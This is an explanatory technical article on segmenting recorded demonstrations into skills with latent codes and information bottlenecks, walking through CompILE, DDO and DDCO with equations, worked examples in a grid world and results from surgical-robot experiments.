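# Segmenting demonstrations with latent skill codes under an information bottleneck

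## What is segmentation with a latent skill code?

Segmentation with a latent skill code is a family of machine-learning methods for dividing recorded behaviour into parts without labels for those parts. The input is a set of demonstrations, which are sequences of states and actions recorded while a person or a program does a task. A model cuts each demonstration into segments of consecutive time steps and gives each segment a skill code, which is a number or a short vector. A policy (a rule that assigns probabilities to actions) must be able to reproduce the actions in that segment from the code and the current state. The code is called "latent" because it is not recorded, so the model has to infer it.

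The methods come mostly from hierarchical reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error and can choose extended behaviours as well as single actions. Researchers in this field want segments that they can reuse as building blocks for new tasks, but Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) write in their survey, *Discovering Temporal Structure*, that it is still not clear what constitutes good structure. Most of the models described here use an information bottleneck, which penalises the information that the codes carry. Researchers hope that the description using the least information will also divide the behaviour into its natural subtasks.

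### One demonstration

For example, *CompILE* (Kipf, Li and colleagues, 2019) uses a 10 by 10 grid with impassable walls and six objects, drawn at random from ten types. An agent has eight actions: it can step north, east, south or west, or pick up an object from the neighbouring square in one of those directions. Each task is a list of objects to collect in order. A program produces the demonstration by computing the shortest route to each object in turn and replacing the last step of each route with a pick-up.

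Suppose the list reads heart, tree, key. The heart lies four squares north of the agent, so the program records three steps north and a pick-up. It then records five steps east and a pick-up for the tree, and two steps south and a pick-up for the key, for a total of thirteen time steps. The natural segmentation is steps 1 to 4, 5 to 10 and 11 to 13, with boundaries at steps 5 and 11.

The model receives the thirteen states (maps of the grid showing walls, objects and agent) and the thirteen actions, but not the list. In *Learning Options via Compression*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this domain for their model, LOVE. Their 2,000 demonstrations, each collecting three objects, also omit the task's instructions.

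The simplest way to learn from such recordings is behavioural cloning, which fits a policy $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ that predicts each action from the current state alone:

$$\max_\theta \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Here that fails because the state doesn't show which list the program is following. In the layout above, the key is due east of the starting square, so if the list had begun with the key, the program would have stepped east from the same state. If the two lists are equally common, the best a cloned policy can do is give each direction a probability of one half, which leaves a prediction error of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats (a nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). A bigger network or more data would not help. When the policy runs, it samples a new action at each step, so it can start towards the heart and then turn towards the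 key.

A model that takes in the whole history does better. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) trained a network to predict the actions of agents in a related grid world with coloured target squares, without giving it the agents' goals. Linear classifiers could then decode the agent's current target from the network's internal activations, with growing confidence as the agent took more steps. But the history helps only once the agent has started to move, and predicting the next action does not by itself mark where one errand ends.

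Giving each segment a code $z$ supplies the missing information. The policy becomes $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, z)$, and in a segment whose code stands for "fetch the heart", the step north becomes predictable. The model can pick the right code during training because it has the whole recording, including the pick-up at the end of the segment. The code only has to make the actions predictable, though, so it may not stand for the heart. Kipf and colleagues found that their codes mostly tracked locations in the grid and were only slightly sensitive to object type.

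### The parts of the model

A latent variable model describes how data could have arisen from something unobserved. In the textbook form given in *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), one first draws a hidden $z$ from a distribution $p(z)$ and then draws the observation from a distribution that depends on $z$. For demonstrations the hidden part consists of the boundaries $b$ and the codes $z$, and the observation is the sequence of actions, given the states. CompILE, with a fixed number $M$ of segments, assigns a demonstration the probability

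$$p_\theta(a \mid s) = \sum_{b,z}\; \prod_{i=1}^{M} p(b_i \mid b_{i-1})\, p(z_i) \prod_{t \,\in\, \text{segment } i} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, z_i).$$

The probability of the recorded actions is a sum over every way of cutting the recording and assigning codes to the segments. Each term is the prior probability of that choice multiplied by the probability of the actions given that choice.

The distributions $p(b_i \mid b_{i-1})$ and $p(z_i)$ are the prior, which gives the probabilities of boundaries and codes before the model has processed a demonstration. In CompILE's prior, all codes are equally likely, and segments near a preset length are more likely than others. $\pi_\theta(a \mid s, z)$ is the skill policy, or decoder.

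"Option" is an older term for nearly the same idea. *Multi-Level Discovery of Deep Options* (Fox, Stoica and colleagues, 2017) defines an option by a control policy $\pi_h(a \mid s)$ and a termination probability $\psi_h(s)$, the chance that the option stops on reaching state $s$. (The general definition also lists the states where an option may start, which this paper leaves out.) "Walk to the heart, pick it up, stop" is an option. Klissarov and colleagues point out that, strictly speaking, a skill code only identifies an option, while the policy and the stopping rule define its behaviour.

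Ideally, we would train the model by evaluating the sum above, but it has a great many terms. With ten codes and any number of segments, the first of the thirteen steps can carry any of the ten codes, and each later step either continues the current segment or starts a new one with any of the ten. That gives $10 \times 11^{12}$, or about 31 trillion, explanations of one short walk. Some models have enough structure to compute the sum without listing every term. The others use an encoder, a second network $q_\phi(b, z \mid a, s)$ that takes in the demonstration and proposes likely boundaries and codes. The encoder uses future steps as well as past ones, so an agent can't use it in the middle of a task. The agent instead relies on the skill policy and a stopping rule that doesn't need future steps. CompILE trains a separate network to decide when to stop.

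Two quantities measure what the codes cost. The first is entropy,

$$H(p) = -\sum_z p(z) \ln p(z),$$

which is the average length of a message naming one code, under the best possible naming scheme. That scheme spends $-\ln p(z)$ nats on code $z$, so common codes get short names. Ten equally common codes have an entropy of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ nats. If two of them do all the work in equal shares, the entropy falls to 0.69.

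The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_z q(z) \ln \frac{q(z)}{p(z)},$$

which measures how far the encoder's answer has moved from the prior. If the encoder returns the prior unchanged, the divergence is zero and the code carries nothing about this demonstration. If it settles with certainty on one of ten equally likely codes, the divergence is 2.30 nats.

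The training objective puts these pieces together. It is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

$$\log p_\theta(a \mid s) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p_\theta(a \mid s, b, z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(b,z \mid a,s) \,\|\, p(b,z)\big).$$

The inequality holds for any encoder because, as *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) explains, a KL divergence is never negative. Raising the right-hand side by gradient ascent therefore never overstates how well the model explains the data. The first term on the right rewards accurate reconstruction of the actions, and its negative is the distortion. The KL term, or rate, penalizes information in the code. The coin toss between heart and key shows how rate and distortion trade off. Naming one of ten codes adds 2.30 nats to the rate and reduces the distortion by 0.69 nats at each step where the state leaves the direction open. If the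 model names a code once per segment, the total reduction in distortion exceeds the added rate after four such steps. CompILE multiplies the KL term by a weight $\beta$ between 0 and 1, called the bottleneck strength, which sets how heavily information is penalized.

One technical obstacle remains. Neural networks learn by following gradients, and a choice among discrete codes or cut points has no useful gradient: nudge the probabilities slightly and the chosen code usually stays the same. Estimators exist that work around this by trial and error, but *Bayesian Nonparametrics for Offline Skill Discovery* (2022) notes that they typically have high variance. Most of these models use the Gumbel-softmax instead, which Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, proposed as a differentiable stand-in for a discrete draw. To sample code $k$ with probability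 $\pi_k$, one can add random noise $g_k = -\ln(-\ln u_k)$ to each $\ln \pi_k$, with $u_k$ uniform between 0 and 1, and take the largest total. The relaxation keeps the noise and replaces "take the largest" with a smooth function:

$$x_k = \frac{\exp\big((\ln \pi_k + g_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\ln \pi_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how soft the choice is. With probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and noise values 0.1, 1.0 and 0.3, a temperature of 1 gives the codes weights of 0.53, 0.37 and 0.09. At a temperature of 0.1, the same draw gives 0.97, 0.03 and almost 0, which is close to choosing only the first code. Because the choice is soft during training, a time step may belong partly to one segment and partly to the next. Kipf and colleagues held the temperature at 1 for their main results, while *Variational Temporal Abstraction* (Kim, Ahn and Bengio, 2019) lowered it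 from 1.0 to 0.1 over the course of training.

### The compression hypothesis

None of this machinery guarantees that the segments will be subtasks. A model can reproduce the thirteen actions perfectly with a new code at every step, or with a single code for the entire walk. The idea that is supposed to rule such answers out is that a short description of behaviour reveals its subtasks. Jiang and colleagues state it most openly. Useful skills have to capture structure that recurs across demonstrations and lasts for a while; compressing data also means finding what recurs; hence, they hypothesise, "compression is a good objective for skill learning". They tie this to the minimum description length principle, under which the best model $\theta$ of data $D$ is the one with the smallest total

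$$L(D) = L(D \mid \theta) + L(\theta),$$

the length of the message plus the length of the model needed to decode it.

In the grid world, suppose for simplicity that each place on the list is an independent draw from the ten types. Spelling out the thirteen actions one by one, with eight possibilities each, takes $13 \ln 8 \approx 27.0$ nats. Sending one code per object takes only $3 \ln 10 \approx 6.9$ nats, because the skill policies and the stopping rule fill in the rest. But sending one code for the whole walk, chosen from the thousand possible lists, takes $\ln 1000$, which is also 6.9 nats, even though the model now needs a thousand skill policies instead of ten. Jiang and colleagues penalise only the length of the message. They rely on the tendency of trained networks towards simple solutions to keep the model short, and their model has a fixed stock of codes, which also discourages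 the thousand-policy solution.

A deeper reason to treat the idea as a hypothesis is that compression picks out whatever repeats in the data, which may not match the units an annotator has in mind. If the key always followed the heart on every list, one code for "heart, then key" would take fewer bits than two codes, though most people would still call it two errands. If many routes shared a corridor, walking down it might get its own code. A single demonstration can't show whether "fetch the heart" is a unit, because giving it a separate code saves bits only when it appears in many lists with different neighbours.

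The idea can at least be tested in the grid world. The program that generated each demonstration has the true list and boundaries, so one can withhold them in training and compare the results against them afterwards. Even there, a recording can be ambiguous. Kipf and colleagues note that in a variant where the agent only has to visit objects, it may walk over one by accident on its way elsewhere, which looks like an extra visit in the recording.

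### From DDO to frozen sequence models

DDO (Fox and colleagues, 2017) fits a preset number of options to make the demonstrations as probable as possible. DDCO (Krishnan, Fox and colleagues, 2017) extends it to continuous robot control and chooses the number of options by testing on held-out demonstrations. Neither has an explicit information penalty, although the limited number of options caps how much a code can convey. In 2019, CompILE introduced the encoder and the weighted KL term. The same year, VTA (Kim and colleagues) inferred boundaries in video sequences under preset limits on the number and length of segments. LOVE (2022) adopted VTA's structure and added actions and a penalty on the message that names the skills. In December 2025, Kobayashi and colleagues first trained a sequence model to predict behaviour, froze it, and then trained a "metacontroller" that steers its internal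 activations through codes under a KL penalty with weight $\alpha$. They also ran CompILE as a baseline on new tasks with longer sequences of targets, in orders absent from the training data, and with a reward only at the end. Its success rate stayed close to zero over a million episodes.

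## How do DDO and DDCO find segments without an information penalty?

DDO assumes that a two-level controller produced each demonstration and searches for the controller that makes the recorded actions most probable. The segmentation is a by-product, with boundaries where that controller would probably have changed option. DDCO adapts this method to robots.

### The two-level controller

Fox and colleagues describe the controller as a loop. A high-level policy $\eta(h \mid s)$ picks an option $h$, which serves as the skill code. The option's policy $\pi_h(a \mid s)$ picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state, where the option terminates with probability $\psi_h(s)$. If it terminates, the high-level policy picks again; otherwise the option continues.

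Let $b_t = 1$ when the high-level policy picks an option at step $t$, and 0 otherwise. (In CompILE's formula $b_i$ was the position of a cut, whereas here every step has its own yes-or-no flag.) Counting time from 0, a demonstration is $\xi = (s_0, a_0, s_1, \dots, s_T)$, and one possible explanation of it is a hidden sequence $\zeta = (b_0, h_0, b_1, h_1, \dots, h_{T-1})$, with $b_0 = 1$. Their joint probability is

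$$P_\theta(\zeta, \xi) = p_0(s_0)\,\eta(h_0 \mid s_0) \prod_{t=1}^{T-1} P_\theta(b_t, h_t \mid h_{t-1}, s_t) \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi_{h_t}(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

where

$$P_\theta(b_t{=}1, h_t \mid h_{t-1}, s_t) = \psi_{h_{t-1}}(s_t)\,\eta(h_t \mid s_t),$$

$$P_\theta(b_t{=}0, h_t \mid h_{t-1}, s_t) = \big(1 - \psi_{h_{t-1}}(s_t)\big)\,\mathbb{1}[h_t = h_{t-1}].$$

Unlike an action chosen by a cloned policy, an option persists over several steps. In the grid world with the heart and the key, the high-level policy has no more information about the list than a cloned policy, so it also has to choose at random. But it chooses only once, and the option then takes the agent all the way to the heart or the key. *Bayesian Nonparametrics for Offline Skill Discovery* includes a small task that isolates this effect. An agent receives a message at time 0, observes only the clock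 from then on, and must repeat the message at time 4. A policy that depends only on the current state can't solve this task, but a controller with one option per message can, provided that the option doesn't terminate early.

### The expectation-gradient step

Training has to raise $\log P_\theta(\xi)$, and $P_\theta(\xi)$ is a sum over all the explanations $\zeta$. Since $\nabla P = P\,\nabla \log P$, the gradient becomes

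$$\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\xi) = \sum_\zeta \frac{P_\theta(\zeta, \xi)}{P_\theta(\xi)}\, \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\zeta, \xi).$$

The fraction is the posterior probability of an explanation given the demonstration, so the gradient is an average over explanations, weighted by that probability. If we knew the true explanation, the problem would be easy, because $\log P_\theta(\zeta,\xi)$ splits into separate terms for $\eta$, $\pi$ and $\psi$.

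Because of that split, the algorithm never needs the probability of a whole explanation. It only needs three quantities for each step and option:

- $u_t(h) = P(h_t = h \mid \xi)$, the probability that option $h$ was active at step $t$
- $v_t(h) = P(b_t = 1, h_t = h \mid \xi)$, the probability that the high-level policy picked $h$ at step $t$
- $w_t(h) = P(h_t = h, b_{t+1} = 0 \mid \xi)$, the probability that $h$ was active at step $t$ and did not terminate afterwards

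With these, the gradient is

$$\sum_{h} \Big[ \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big( v_t(h) \nabla \log \eta(h \mid s_t) + u_t(h) \nabla \log \pi_h(a_t \mid s_t) \big) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-2} \big( (u_t(h) - w_t(h)) \nabla \log \psi_h(s_{t+1}) + w_t(h) \nabla \log (1 - \psi_h(s_{t+1})) \big) \Big].$$

Each option learns to imitate the recorded actions in proportion to $u_t(h)$, the probability that it was active, which Fox and colleagues liken to soft clustering. The probability that the option was active and then terminated, $u_t(h) - w_t(h)$, pushes its termination probability up, while the probability that it was active and continued, $w_t(h)$, pushes its termination probability down.

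A forward-backward algorithm, of the kind long used for hidden Markov models, computes all three exactly. Write $P(h' \mid h, s) = \psi_h(s)\eta(h' \mid s) + (1 - \psi_h(s))\mathbb{1}[h = h']$ for the probability of having option $h'$ after option $h$, by either route. Leaving out the environment's dynamics, the forward pass starts from $\phi_0(h) = \eta(h \mid s_0)$ and the backward pass from $\omega_{T-1}(h) = \pi_h(a_{T-1} \mid s_{T-1})$. They then apply

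$$\phi_{t+1}(h') = \sum_h \phi_t(h)\,\pi_h(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(h' \mid h, s_{t+1}),$$

$$\omega_t(h) = \pi_h(a_t \mid s_t) \sum_{h'} P(h' \mid h, s_{t+1})\,\omega_{t+1}(h').$$

Dividing $\phi_t(h)\,\omega_t(h)$ by its sum over options gives $u_t(h)$. The dynamics contribute the same factor to every explanation, and that factor cancels in the division, so DDO needs no model of how the environment responds to actions. The computation grows with the number of steps times the square of the number of options. For the thirteen-step walk with ten options, each pass handles about 1,200 pairs of options, compared with 31 trillion explanations in the full sum.

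DDO computes the posterior exactly from the controller's own parameters, so it needs neither a separate encoder network nor a Gumbel-softmax approximation. The older expectation-maximisation method computes the same posteriors, but then solves for the best parameters before recomputing the posteriors. Fox and colleagues consider that optimisation infeasible for deep networks, so they take one gradient step instead.

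### Two steps by hand

Suppose a demonstration has two actions, L and then R. Option 1 chooses L with probability 0.9, and option 2 chooses R with probability 0.9. Both terminate with probability 0.2, and the high-level policy picks each option half the time. The probability of having the same option at the second step is $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$, because the first option can either continue or terminate and be picked again. The probability of switching to the other option is 0.1.

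| Options at the two steps | Calculation | Weight | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.0405 | 0.33 |
| 1, 2 | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.0405 | 0.33 |
| 2, 2 | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.0405 | 0.33 |
| 2, 1 | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.004 |

The weights add up to 0.122, the probability of the two actions. Most people would segment the demonstration by switching from option 1 to option 2, but that explanation has a posterior of only 0.33. Staying is nine times as likely as switching, and option 2 is nine times as likely as option 1 to produce the second action, so the first three explanations are equally probable.

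The gradient moves each option's termination probability toward its posterior value. Option 1 was active at the first step with probability $u_0(1) = 0.66$. It was active and continued with probability $w_0(1) = 0.30$, so it was active and terminated with probability 0.37. Given that it was active, it therefore terminated with probability 0.56. This is well above the current setting of 0.2, so the gradient raises $\psi_1$ in the second state. For option 2, the posterior termination probability is 0.12, so the gradient lowers $\psi_2$ there. If training moved both termination probabilities all the way to these values and changed nothing else, the posterior for the switch would rise from 0.33 to 0.60, and the probability of the demonstration from 0.122 to 0.188.

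The probability of a boundary is slightly higher than the probability of a switch, because the high-level policy sometimes picks the option that has just terminated. Adding $v_1(1) = 0.04$ and $v_1(2) = 0.37$ gives a probability of 0.41 for a boundary at the second step.

### What limits the information

The only hard limit on the information an option can convey is the small, discrete set of options. A choice among five carries at most $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$ nats. But nothing limits the number of choices, so a controller that picked one of five options at each of 15 steps could convey up to about 24 nats.

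The likelihood does penalise switching. In the example above, switching adds $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$ nats more to the negative log-likelihood than staying. But training changes the size of this penalty. After the termination update, switching away from option 1 adds only 0.96 nats more than staying with it, and the penalty could fall almost to zero if a switch always happened in a recognisable state. That is reasonable for a boundary at a doorway, for example, but it also means that DDO has no counterpart to the bottleneck strength, which would let a researcher keep the penalty high.

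Fox and colleagues point out that a sufficiently expressive option can represent any policy without ever terminating. A sufficiently expressive high-level policy can do the same with options that each perform one action and stop. Jiang and colleagues later made this their main objection to maximum likelihood, which can't distinguish such solutions from useful ones. DDO guards against them by limiting how expressive its components are. In its main grid-world experiment, every network has a single hidden layer with two units. Another precaution is to fix the high-level policy so that it picks all options equally often. If the options then terminated at every step, the model would predict each action from the average of all the option policies, so options that behave differently only fit the data well when they persist.

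These choices affect the resulting segments. The main experiment used a 15 by 11 grid with four rooms, where an agent collects an apple that reappears in random places. Fox and colleagues computed the best policy, recorded 50 demonstrations of 1,000 steps, and trained four options with the high-level policy fixed. Two options moved the agent between the upper and lower rooms, and two moved it from side to side. They then trained four more options on top of these, and each took the agent to a particular room. So "go to the top left room" was two segments at one level and one at the next. When they trained the high-level policy too, one option covered only a short corridor, and reaching a room could take three options in a row.

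The options also depended on how training started. In a grid with two rooms, one run produced an option for leaving each room. When Fox and colleagues first grouped similar state-action pairs and trained an initial policy on each group, they got one option for moving from the rooms to the centre and another for moving from the centre to the rooms. Both divisions are sensible, and training on likelihood alone did not consistently produce the same one.

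Useful options don't have to be unique, and Fox and colleagues mainly wanted to speed up reinforcement learning. In the four-room grid, agents with the discovered options earned about as much after 1,000 episodes as agents with only basic actions earned after 5,000. On Atari games, the researchers trained an agent for 1,000 episodes, recorded 100 demonstrations from it, extracted options and restarted training with those options available. This clearly beat uninterrupted training in four of five games, although they had tuned the number of options based on performance.

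In 2022, *Bayesian Nonparametrics for Offline Skill Discovery* trained nearly the same controller with an encoder and the Gumbel-softmax. Its options led to higher Atari scores than DDO's in every game tested except Asteroids. On Space Invaders, with seven options and 300-step demonstrations, its average score was 583 and DDO's was 479. DDO ran out of memory on 1,000-step demonstrations. The two methods differ in more than their inference, but DDO's exact posteriors evidently didn't guarantee better options.

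### Choosing the number of options

The user of DDO must set the number of options $k$. Choosing the $k$ with the highest training likelihood fails because a model with $k+1$ options can always copy a model with $k$ options by never using the extra one, so the best achievable likelihood never falls as $k$ grows. Tuning $k$ by running the finished policy is slow and expensive on a physical robot.

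DDCO chooses the number of options, $k$, by 10-fold cross-validation. Krishnan and colleagues split the demonstrations into ten parts. For each candidate $k$, they train on nine parts and compute the log-likelihood of the tenth, repeating this until every part has been held out once. They choose the $k$ with the highest average and retrain on all the demonstrations. An option that only memorises details of a few training demonstrations lowers the log-likelihood of the held-out ones, so the average can peak and then fall as $k$ grows.

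They tested this on a simulated arm with three links that pushes a box along a surface to random goals without toppling it. A motion planner supplied the demonstrations. The arm needs a forehand push for goals on one side and a backhand push for goals on the other, so one might expect two options. Cross-validation chose two when each option was a small neural network, but five when each option was linear. The held-out likelihood peaked at the same $k$ as the reward, so it was a good guide to performance. It was a poor guide to how many skills the task contains, because the answer changed with the capacity of the option policies while the task stayed the same. (A later alternative, nonparametric priors, lets the number of options grow during training.)

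### Options and direct control in one output

Robot controls, such as joint velocities, are continuous, which requires only a small change to the options. Krishnan and colleagues let each option output the mean of a Gaussian distribution with fixed variance, so imitation amounts to minimising the squared distance between that mean and the recorded control.

The high-level policy is harder to adapt, because they also want it to be able to skip the options and control the robot itself for a step. Its output then has to be a discrete choice in some cases and a continuous vector in others. Their network outputs $k+1$ probabilities, one for each option and one for direct control (written $h^c$), together with a mean control $\mu_\eta(s)$. The density of a direct control $a$ is

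$$\eta(a \mid s) = \eta(h^c \mid s)\; \mathcal{N}\big(a;\, \mu_\eta(s), \sigma^2\big), \qquad \eta(h^c \mid s) = 1 - \sum_{h} \eta(h \mid s).$$

Training works as before, except that it also computes the posterior probability $v_t(h^c)$ that the high-level policy controlled the robot at step $t$. This probability weights the squared error of $\mu_\eta$.

On the pushing task, the high-level policy used direct control often when it had few options and less often as the number grew, so direct control filled gaps that the options left. Direct control can also lead to another useless solution, which Krishnan and colleagues call "high-fitting". If the high-level policy is expressive enough, it can control the robot at every step and ignore the options, which reduces the model to behavioural cloning without segments. To avoid this, they first train the options under a fixed, uniform high-level policy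 and add direct control later. In the comparisons with flat policies described next, the high-level policies could only choose options.

### Results on robots

In the pushing task, a flat neural network needed 60 demonstrations to reach the maximum reward, and DDCO with two network options needed 30. This is a twofold reduction, although the paper's abstract reports a threefold one. When the policies received camera images instead of joint angles and positions, the reduction was only 30 percent.

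The needle-insertion experiment used a da Vinci surgical robot, which had to grasp a needle, turn it parallel to a piece of artificial tissue and insert it into a target region 1 cm across. Each attempt lasted 15 steps. Krishnan and colleagues collected 100 demonstrations by running a fixed program and correcting the arm by hand when it went wrong. They then ran each method ten times:

| Method | Grasped the needle | Grasped and inserted it |
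|---|---|---|
| Fixed program | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| One flat network | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| A separate network for each of the 15 steps | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| DDCO with five options | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The row with 15 networks is the most informative comparison for segmentation, since it amounts to one-step collapse with a new skill at every step. DDCO succeeded in only two more trials out of ten, and the whole advantage came from grasping, because after a successful grasp the 15 networks inserted the needle six times out of seven and DDCO eight times out of ten. Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the differences are not statistically significant. Fisher's exact test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.63 for DDCO against the 15 networks and 0.07 against the flat network. DDCO's held-out log-likelihood was 24 percent better than that of the 15 networks and 45 percent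 better than that of the flat network, which is stronger evidence that its five options predict the demonstrator's controls well.

In the bin-picking experiment, the same kind of robot took needles and pins from a pile and sorted them into two cups. Krishnan and colleagues trained on 60 demonstrations containing 450 grasps and used cross-validation to set the number of options at four. The robot picked up exactly one object in 66 of 99 attempts, reacted correctly to 33 of 34 failed grasps, and cleared the bin in seven of ten trials. They report no flat policy for this task, so the experiment shows that a controller with options can do the task but not that the options helped.

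### Comparisons with annotated phases

In the DDCO paper, Krishnan and colleagues judge the segments by eye and do not score them against annotated phases. For needle insertion, they colour two demonstrations by the most likely option and identify three segments, which they call grasping, lifting and orienting. The two demonstrations share the first two options and differ in the third, where the needle has to turn in different directions. For bin picking, they average the option probabilities over the 60 demonstrations at each of the first ten steps and report that the options correspond to phases such as moving to the needle and grasping it. The bin-picking chart is especially weak evidence because each grasp-lift-move-drop sequence followed a ten-step routine, so options that only tracked the time since the start would produce a similar chart.

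To measure whether repeated training runs give the same segments, they labelled every step with its most likely option and compared ten runs using normalised mutual information, which is 0 for unrelated labellings and 1 for identical ones. Runs agreed more when training started from policies fitted to clusters of similar states, and when the options were trained before the high-level policy. Random starting policies fit continuous controls so badly that small differences between them can change the whole hierarchy. The clustering makes the result more repeatable, but it also favours segments that follow regions of the state space.

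In the original DDO paper, Fox and colleagues compared DDO's boundaries with expert labels on JIGSAWS, a public dataset in which eight surgeons use a da Vinci robot to practise suturing, knot tying and needle passing, and experts label the activity in each video frame. Of the boundaries DDO placed, 72 percent had exactly one expert boundary in a 300-millisecond window around them, compared with 14 percent for random guessing. This is good evidence that the boundaries are far from arbitrary. However, the score is a form of precision, since it checks only the boundaries DDO placed, so a model that found a few obvious transitions and missed all the others could still score well.

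## How does CompILE learn boundaries and skill codes together?

DDO can compute its posterior exactly because its policies and termination probabilities depend only on the current state and option. Kipf and colleagues considered this too limiting because it restricts the model to discrete codes and rules out inference networks that depend on where the current segment began. CompILE gives up the exact posterior and instead trains an encoder that processes a stretch of the recording and predicts a boundary and a code for it.

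The boundary and the skill code depend on each other. A code for "fetch the heart" fits only if the encoder has picked out the right steps, and the right steps are the ones that a single code can explain. CompILE makes both choices soft during training so that gradient ascent can adjust them together. A boundary can, for example, put 80 percent of its weight on one step and 20 percent on the next.

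### How the model assumes demonstrations arise

*Bayesian Nonparametrics for Offline Skill Discovery* restates CompILE's model as a sampling procedure that repeatedly draws a code, draws a number of steps, and chooses actions with that code's policy until the steps run out. Here $b_i$ is the first time step after segment $i$, with $b_0 = 1$ and $b_M = T + 1$. The thirteen-step walk to the heart, the tree and the key has $b_1 = 5$, $b_2 = 11$ and $b_3 = 14$. The model allows two successive boundaries to coincide, which makes the segment between them empty.

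The prior treats the codes of different segments as independent, so the sum over codes can move inside the product over segments:

$$p_\theta(a \mid s) = \sum_{b} \prod_{i=1}^{M} p(b_i \mid b_{i-1}) \left[ \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \; \prod_{t = b_{i-1}}^{b_i - 1} \pi_k(a_t \mid s_t) \right].$$

The bracketed term is the probability that code $k$'s policy gives to all the actions in the segment, averaged over the $K$ codes. *Bayesian Nonparametrics for Offline Skill Discovery* calls the full sum intractable, which overstates the difficulty when the codes are discrete. For the thirteen-step walk, there are 105 ways to place two ordered boundaries and 1,000 ways to assign ten codes to three segments, so the sum has 105,000 terms. A dynamic programme over the boundaries would need far fewer operations. The encoder is hard to avoid when the codes are continuous, because the sum over codes is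 then an integral. Kipf and colleagues wanted one training method for both discrete and continuous codes.

CompILE's uniform prior on codes does not depend on the state or the previous code. DDO's high-level policy can learn, for example, that the agent usually fetches the heart when it starts in a certain room. CompILE has no such policy, so an agent that uses its skills on a new task needs a separate controller to choose among them.

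The prior on segment length is a Poisson distribution with rate $\lambda$, cut off at the end of the demonstration and rescaled to add up to 1:

$$p(b_i \mid b_{i-1}) \;\propto\; e^{-\lambda}\, \frac{\lambda^{\,b_i - b_{i-1}}}{(b_i - b_{i-1})!}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is a preferred segment length in time steps, not LOVE's bottleneck strength, which uses the same letter. Kipf and colleagues set it to 3 in all their experiments. They say that the prior helps to avoid both one-step collapse and whole-trajectory collapse, but it discourages whole-trajectory collapse much more strongly. The most likely lengths are 2 and 3, each with probability 0.22. A length of 1 still has probability 0.15, so its log-probability is only 0.41 nats lower than that of the preferred length. A single segment covering all thirteen steps has probability 0.000013, which is 9.8 nats lower.

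### An encoder that handles one segment at a time

Write $x_t$ for the state and action at step $t$. The encoder's distribution over boundaries and codes is

$$q_\phi(b, z \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{M} q_\phi(b_i \mid x_{b_{i-1}:T})\; q_\phi(z_i \mid x_{b_{i-1}:b_i - 1}).$$

The encoder places each boundary using everything from the previous boundary to the end of the recording, then chooses a code using only the steps inside the segment. It then removes those steps and applies the same networks to the remainder. On the walk, the first pass should place a boundary at step 5 and choose a code for steps 1 to 4. The second pass treats step 5 as the start of a new recording.

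Nothing before the previous boundary affects the current pass, and every pass uses the same parameters. This let Kipf and colleagues train the encoder on demonstrations with three subtasks and then run it for five passes on demonstrations with five.

The encoder contains an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a hidden state from step to step. In the grid world, a small convolutional network first turns each map into a vector, and the encoder attaches an embedding of the action to it. The LSTM has two output heads. The boundary head produces one score per step, and a softmax over the steps turns these scores into the distribution $q(b_i)$. The code head produces $K$ scores, one per code, and the encoder takes these scores from the last step of the segment.

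The LSTM runs only forwards, so the score for a boundary at step 5 depends on the steps up to and including step 5. Later steps affect the boundary's probability only through the softmax, which compares that score with the scores of other steps. This is enough when the end of an errand is recognisable on its own, as with a pick-up. It is a limitation when only later steps could show whether the errand has ended, as with accidental visits in the grid world.

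### Soft segment masks

During training, $b_1$ is a Gumbel-softmax sample, which spreads weight over several steps, so the recording has no definite place to cut. CompILE instead computes the probability that each step belongs to each segment.

Let $c_j(t)$ be the cumulative sum of boundary $j$'s distribution:

$$c_j(t) = \sum_{k \le t} q(b_j = k) = P(b_j \le t).$$

A step $t$ lies in segment $i$ if boundary $i$ is still to come and all the earlier boundaries have passed. Treating the boundaries as independent, the probability of this is

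$$P(t \in C_i) = \big[1 - c_i(t)\big] \prod_{j=0}^{i-1} c_j(t),$$

with $c_0(t) = 1$ because the first segment starts at once, and $c_M(t) = 0$ because the last boundary lies beyond the recording.

In a recording with four steps and two segments, the encoder might put the boundary at step 3 with probability 0.8 and at step 4 with probability 0.2.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
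| $q(b_1 = t)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Cumulative sum $c_1(t)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Segment 1: $1 - c_1(t)$ | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Segment 2: $c_1(t)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

The masks add up to 1 at every step for any number of segments. Let $P_i(t)$ be the product of the cumulative sums from $c_0$ to $c_i$. The mask for segment $i$ equals $P_{i-1}(t) - P_i(t)$, so the intermediate terms cancel in the sum and leave $P_0(t) - P_M(t) = 1 - 0$. Every action therefore gets a total weight of 1, and the model can't improve its score by leaving out difficult steps.

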